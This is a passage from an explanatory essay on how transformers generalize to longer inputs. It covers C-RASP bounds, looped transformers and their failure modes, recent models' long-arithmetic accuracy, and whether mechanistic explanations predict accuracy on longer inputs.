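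The result also limits what we can learn from looking inside a network, because even someone who knew its complete C-RASP program would have no general method for deciding whether that program always agrees with the intended one. Some programs are still easy to check, such as Wei's binary adder.

For transformers that round numbers everywhere, including inside attention, Yang and colleagues found a sufficient length, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only strings with at least 2²⁰ a's needs only about 20 bits to store its threshold. On strings shorter than about a million symbols, it gives the same answers as a program that accepts nothing, just as Kripke's quus matches addition for small numbers. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a program. *Length Generalization for Transformers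 via Compression* (2026) obtains a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring the compressed length of strings, and still calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one available.

The theory also doesn't predict which of several possible programs a network will learn. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, yet Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage networks didn't extend sorting to longer inputs. Ordinary training settings can matter too. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that language models got worse at handling long texts when trained for too long, and that penalising large weights sped up the decline. Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of a network's activity, slowed it. A similar penalty on large weights had pushed Nanda's modular addition network towards its general method, so a setting that helps with new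 inputs of the same length may hurt with longer ones.

### Repeating a layer

A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer numbers without more weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes addition as a RASP-L program that repeats once for each step of the problem, and reports that looped networks trained this way generalize to longer numbers better than other networks do.

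Looped networks don't reliably stay accurate on longer inputs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained them on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Among networks that did equally well in training, some stayed accurate on longer sums and others failed almost as soon as the sums exceeded the training length. One cause was that a network trained to repeat its loop exactly once per digit can come to depend on stopping at that point.

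| Repetitions in training | Best stopping point, chosen with the answer known | Stopping point the method uses | Spread between networks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Equal to the number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Up to 5 more or fewer than that, at random | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned by the network | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

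Varying the number of repetitions made the networks more alike. Letting them learn when to stop gave the best accuracy on long sums, but average accuracy was still above 90% only up to 30 digits. On a copying task, learned stopping made the networks more consistent but less accurate, so agreement between networks is not evidence that they have found a method that works on longer inputs.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines why looped networks eventually fail. Its main task is to start from one item and follow a list of relations to the last item, like finding someone's mother's employer's city. One kind of looped network kept the current item at a fixed position and moved on to the next relation with each repetition. When the researchers replaced that item with the current item from another problem, the network applied the next relation to the new item, as expected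 if it was using this method. This worked even for steps beyond the longest training problems, which had 12 tokens.

On problems of 30 tokens, the same network mostly failed, getting the next item right only 5.5% of the time for steps 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the fixed position with the one from a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6%. The network could still carry out the step, but the state it was working on had degraded.

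Errors also last, because these networks showed little ability to recover from a mistake. If h_k is the chance of a first error at step k, the chance of getting through K steps without one is

S_K = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

With a constant 2% chance of error at each step, a network completes 11 steps without error 80% of the time and 29 steps 56% of the time. If the chance of error rises to 4% after step 11, the network completes 29 steps only 38% of the time. A network can look dependable at the training length and still fail on inputs not much longer, even though it uses the same method.

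Liang and colleagues also studied a second kind of looped network, which passed its results from one relation to the next. In one test they could still decode an old item from the network's activity 97% of the time, although the network could hardly use it any more for the next step. Adding a single direction to the activity made the item usable again. This is an example of the problem with probes that Barez and colleagues warn about.

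Some networks got long problems right without the expected intermediate results. In one task, a network repeatedly multiplied a number by a given factor, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 50. Multiplying 7 or 12 by 10 gives the same remainder, so a network about to multiply by 10 doesn't need to distinguish them. Looped networks often handled longer inputs correctly on tasks that allow such shortcuts, even when Liang and colleagues could barely find the earlier results inside the networks.

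### Long arithmetic in recent models

Large language models have become much better at multiplying short numbers without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and GPT-5.5 98.5%. Models still differ widely on larger products. On *LLM Mental Math*, three models got perfect scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 out of 35 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

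In the hundred-digit test by Bie and colleagues, the accuracy of every 2025 model fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code, usually a short Python script it wrote itself. Gemini was also almost perfect on Yan and colleagues' shorter sums, where it could write out its steps, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show how much writing out the steps helped.

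Code replaces the network's own method of adding with a known algorithm, but the model still has to copy both numbers into the script. Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings either. Their result concerns inputs of unlimited length, though, and Gemini evidently managed 100 digits. None of these tests includes the newest models of late 2026, so they don't show how well those models handle long sums and products unaided, with written steps or with code.

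### Forecasts and later explanations

Most of the mechanisms in these studies explained failures researchers had already seen. Shintani worked out the carry flag from networks that failed on three-digit sums, although the comparison with matched extra data then tested the idea fairly. Liang and colleagues traced the degraded states in problems already too long for the network.

Zhou and colleagues have the best claim to having predicted accuracy on longer inputs. They used their conjecture to choose changes that should help, such as reversing the answer, and these did help. They also expected that having a network write out steps for finding the most common item would hurt, because the steps need a more complicated program than the task itself, and it did. But these predictions are about tasks, so we can't use them to tell which of two sorting networks with the same training will fail. Zhou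 and colleagues also don't claim that a network's weights follow the program.

Gatmiry and colleagues' ablation does separate individual networks, using only lists of the training length. Someone who had seen the result for sorting could use it to pick out new sorting networks that will extend. The same person would pick the wrong networks for finding the smallest number, and would wrongly reject every single-stage sorter with two heads. To get the direction right, they would need to know which inputs each method handles badly and how common those inputs become. If a network gets a share a_k of inputs of kind k right, and these make up a share p_k(L) of all inputs at length L, its accuracy at that length should be

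A(L) = Σ_k p_k(L) · a_k

As lists get longer, crowded lists become more common in sorting, and single-stage networks are bad at them. In finding the smallest number, lists with many values near the minimum become more common, and two-stage networks are bad at those. The formula gets the direction of the change in accuracy right in both cases, but it was applied after the results were known. A real test would be to measure each a_k on short lists for a new task and publish the forecast before anyone tried longer ones. The formula also assumes that a_k doesn't change with length, which is false for Liang and colleagues' looped networks.

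If a network computes an answer only when it gets every input right, a perfect score on random lists of 16 numbers does not prove that it computes sorting. This standard correctly rejects a single-stage sorter for failing on one short list of consecutive numbers. It also rejects both kinds of minimum-finding network, because each fails on some short lists, so it gives no reason to expect one kind to do better than the other on long lists.

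The view that computing requires matching internal steps better explains failures, and only it could support a guarantee. It was less successful at predicting accuracy. Liang and colleagues' network followed the right steps on inputs slightly longer than those it was trained on, but still broke down at 30 tokens. Other looped networks handled longer inputs than they were trained on without showing the expected steps.

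The view that computing comes in mixtures and degrees predicted accuracy on longer inputs best, though only by a little and mostly after the results were known. Its predictions depend on which part of a network handles which inputs, and for sorting and finding the smallest number they had the right direction each time. Researchers identify these parts through ablations and forced attention, the kind of experiment that the second view relies on. Each prediction is for a given mix of inputs, so a user who mostly sorts consecutive numbers would need a different prediction from one who sorts random ones.
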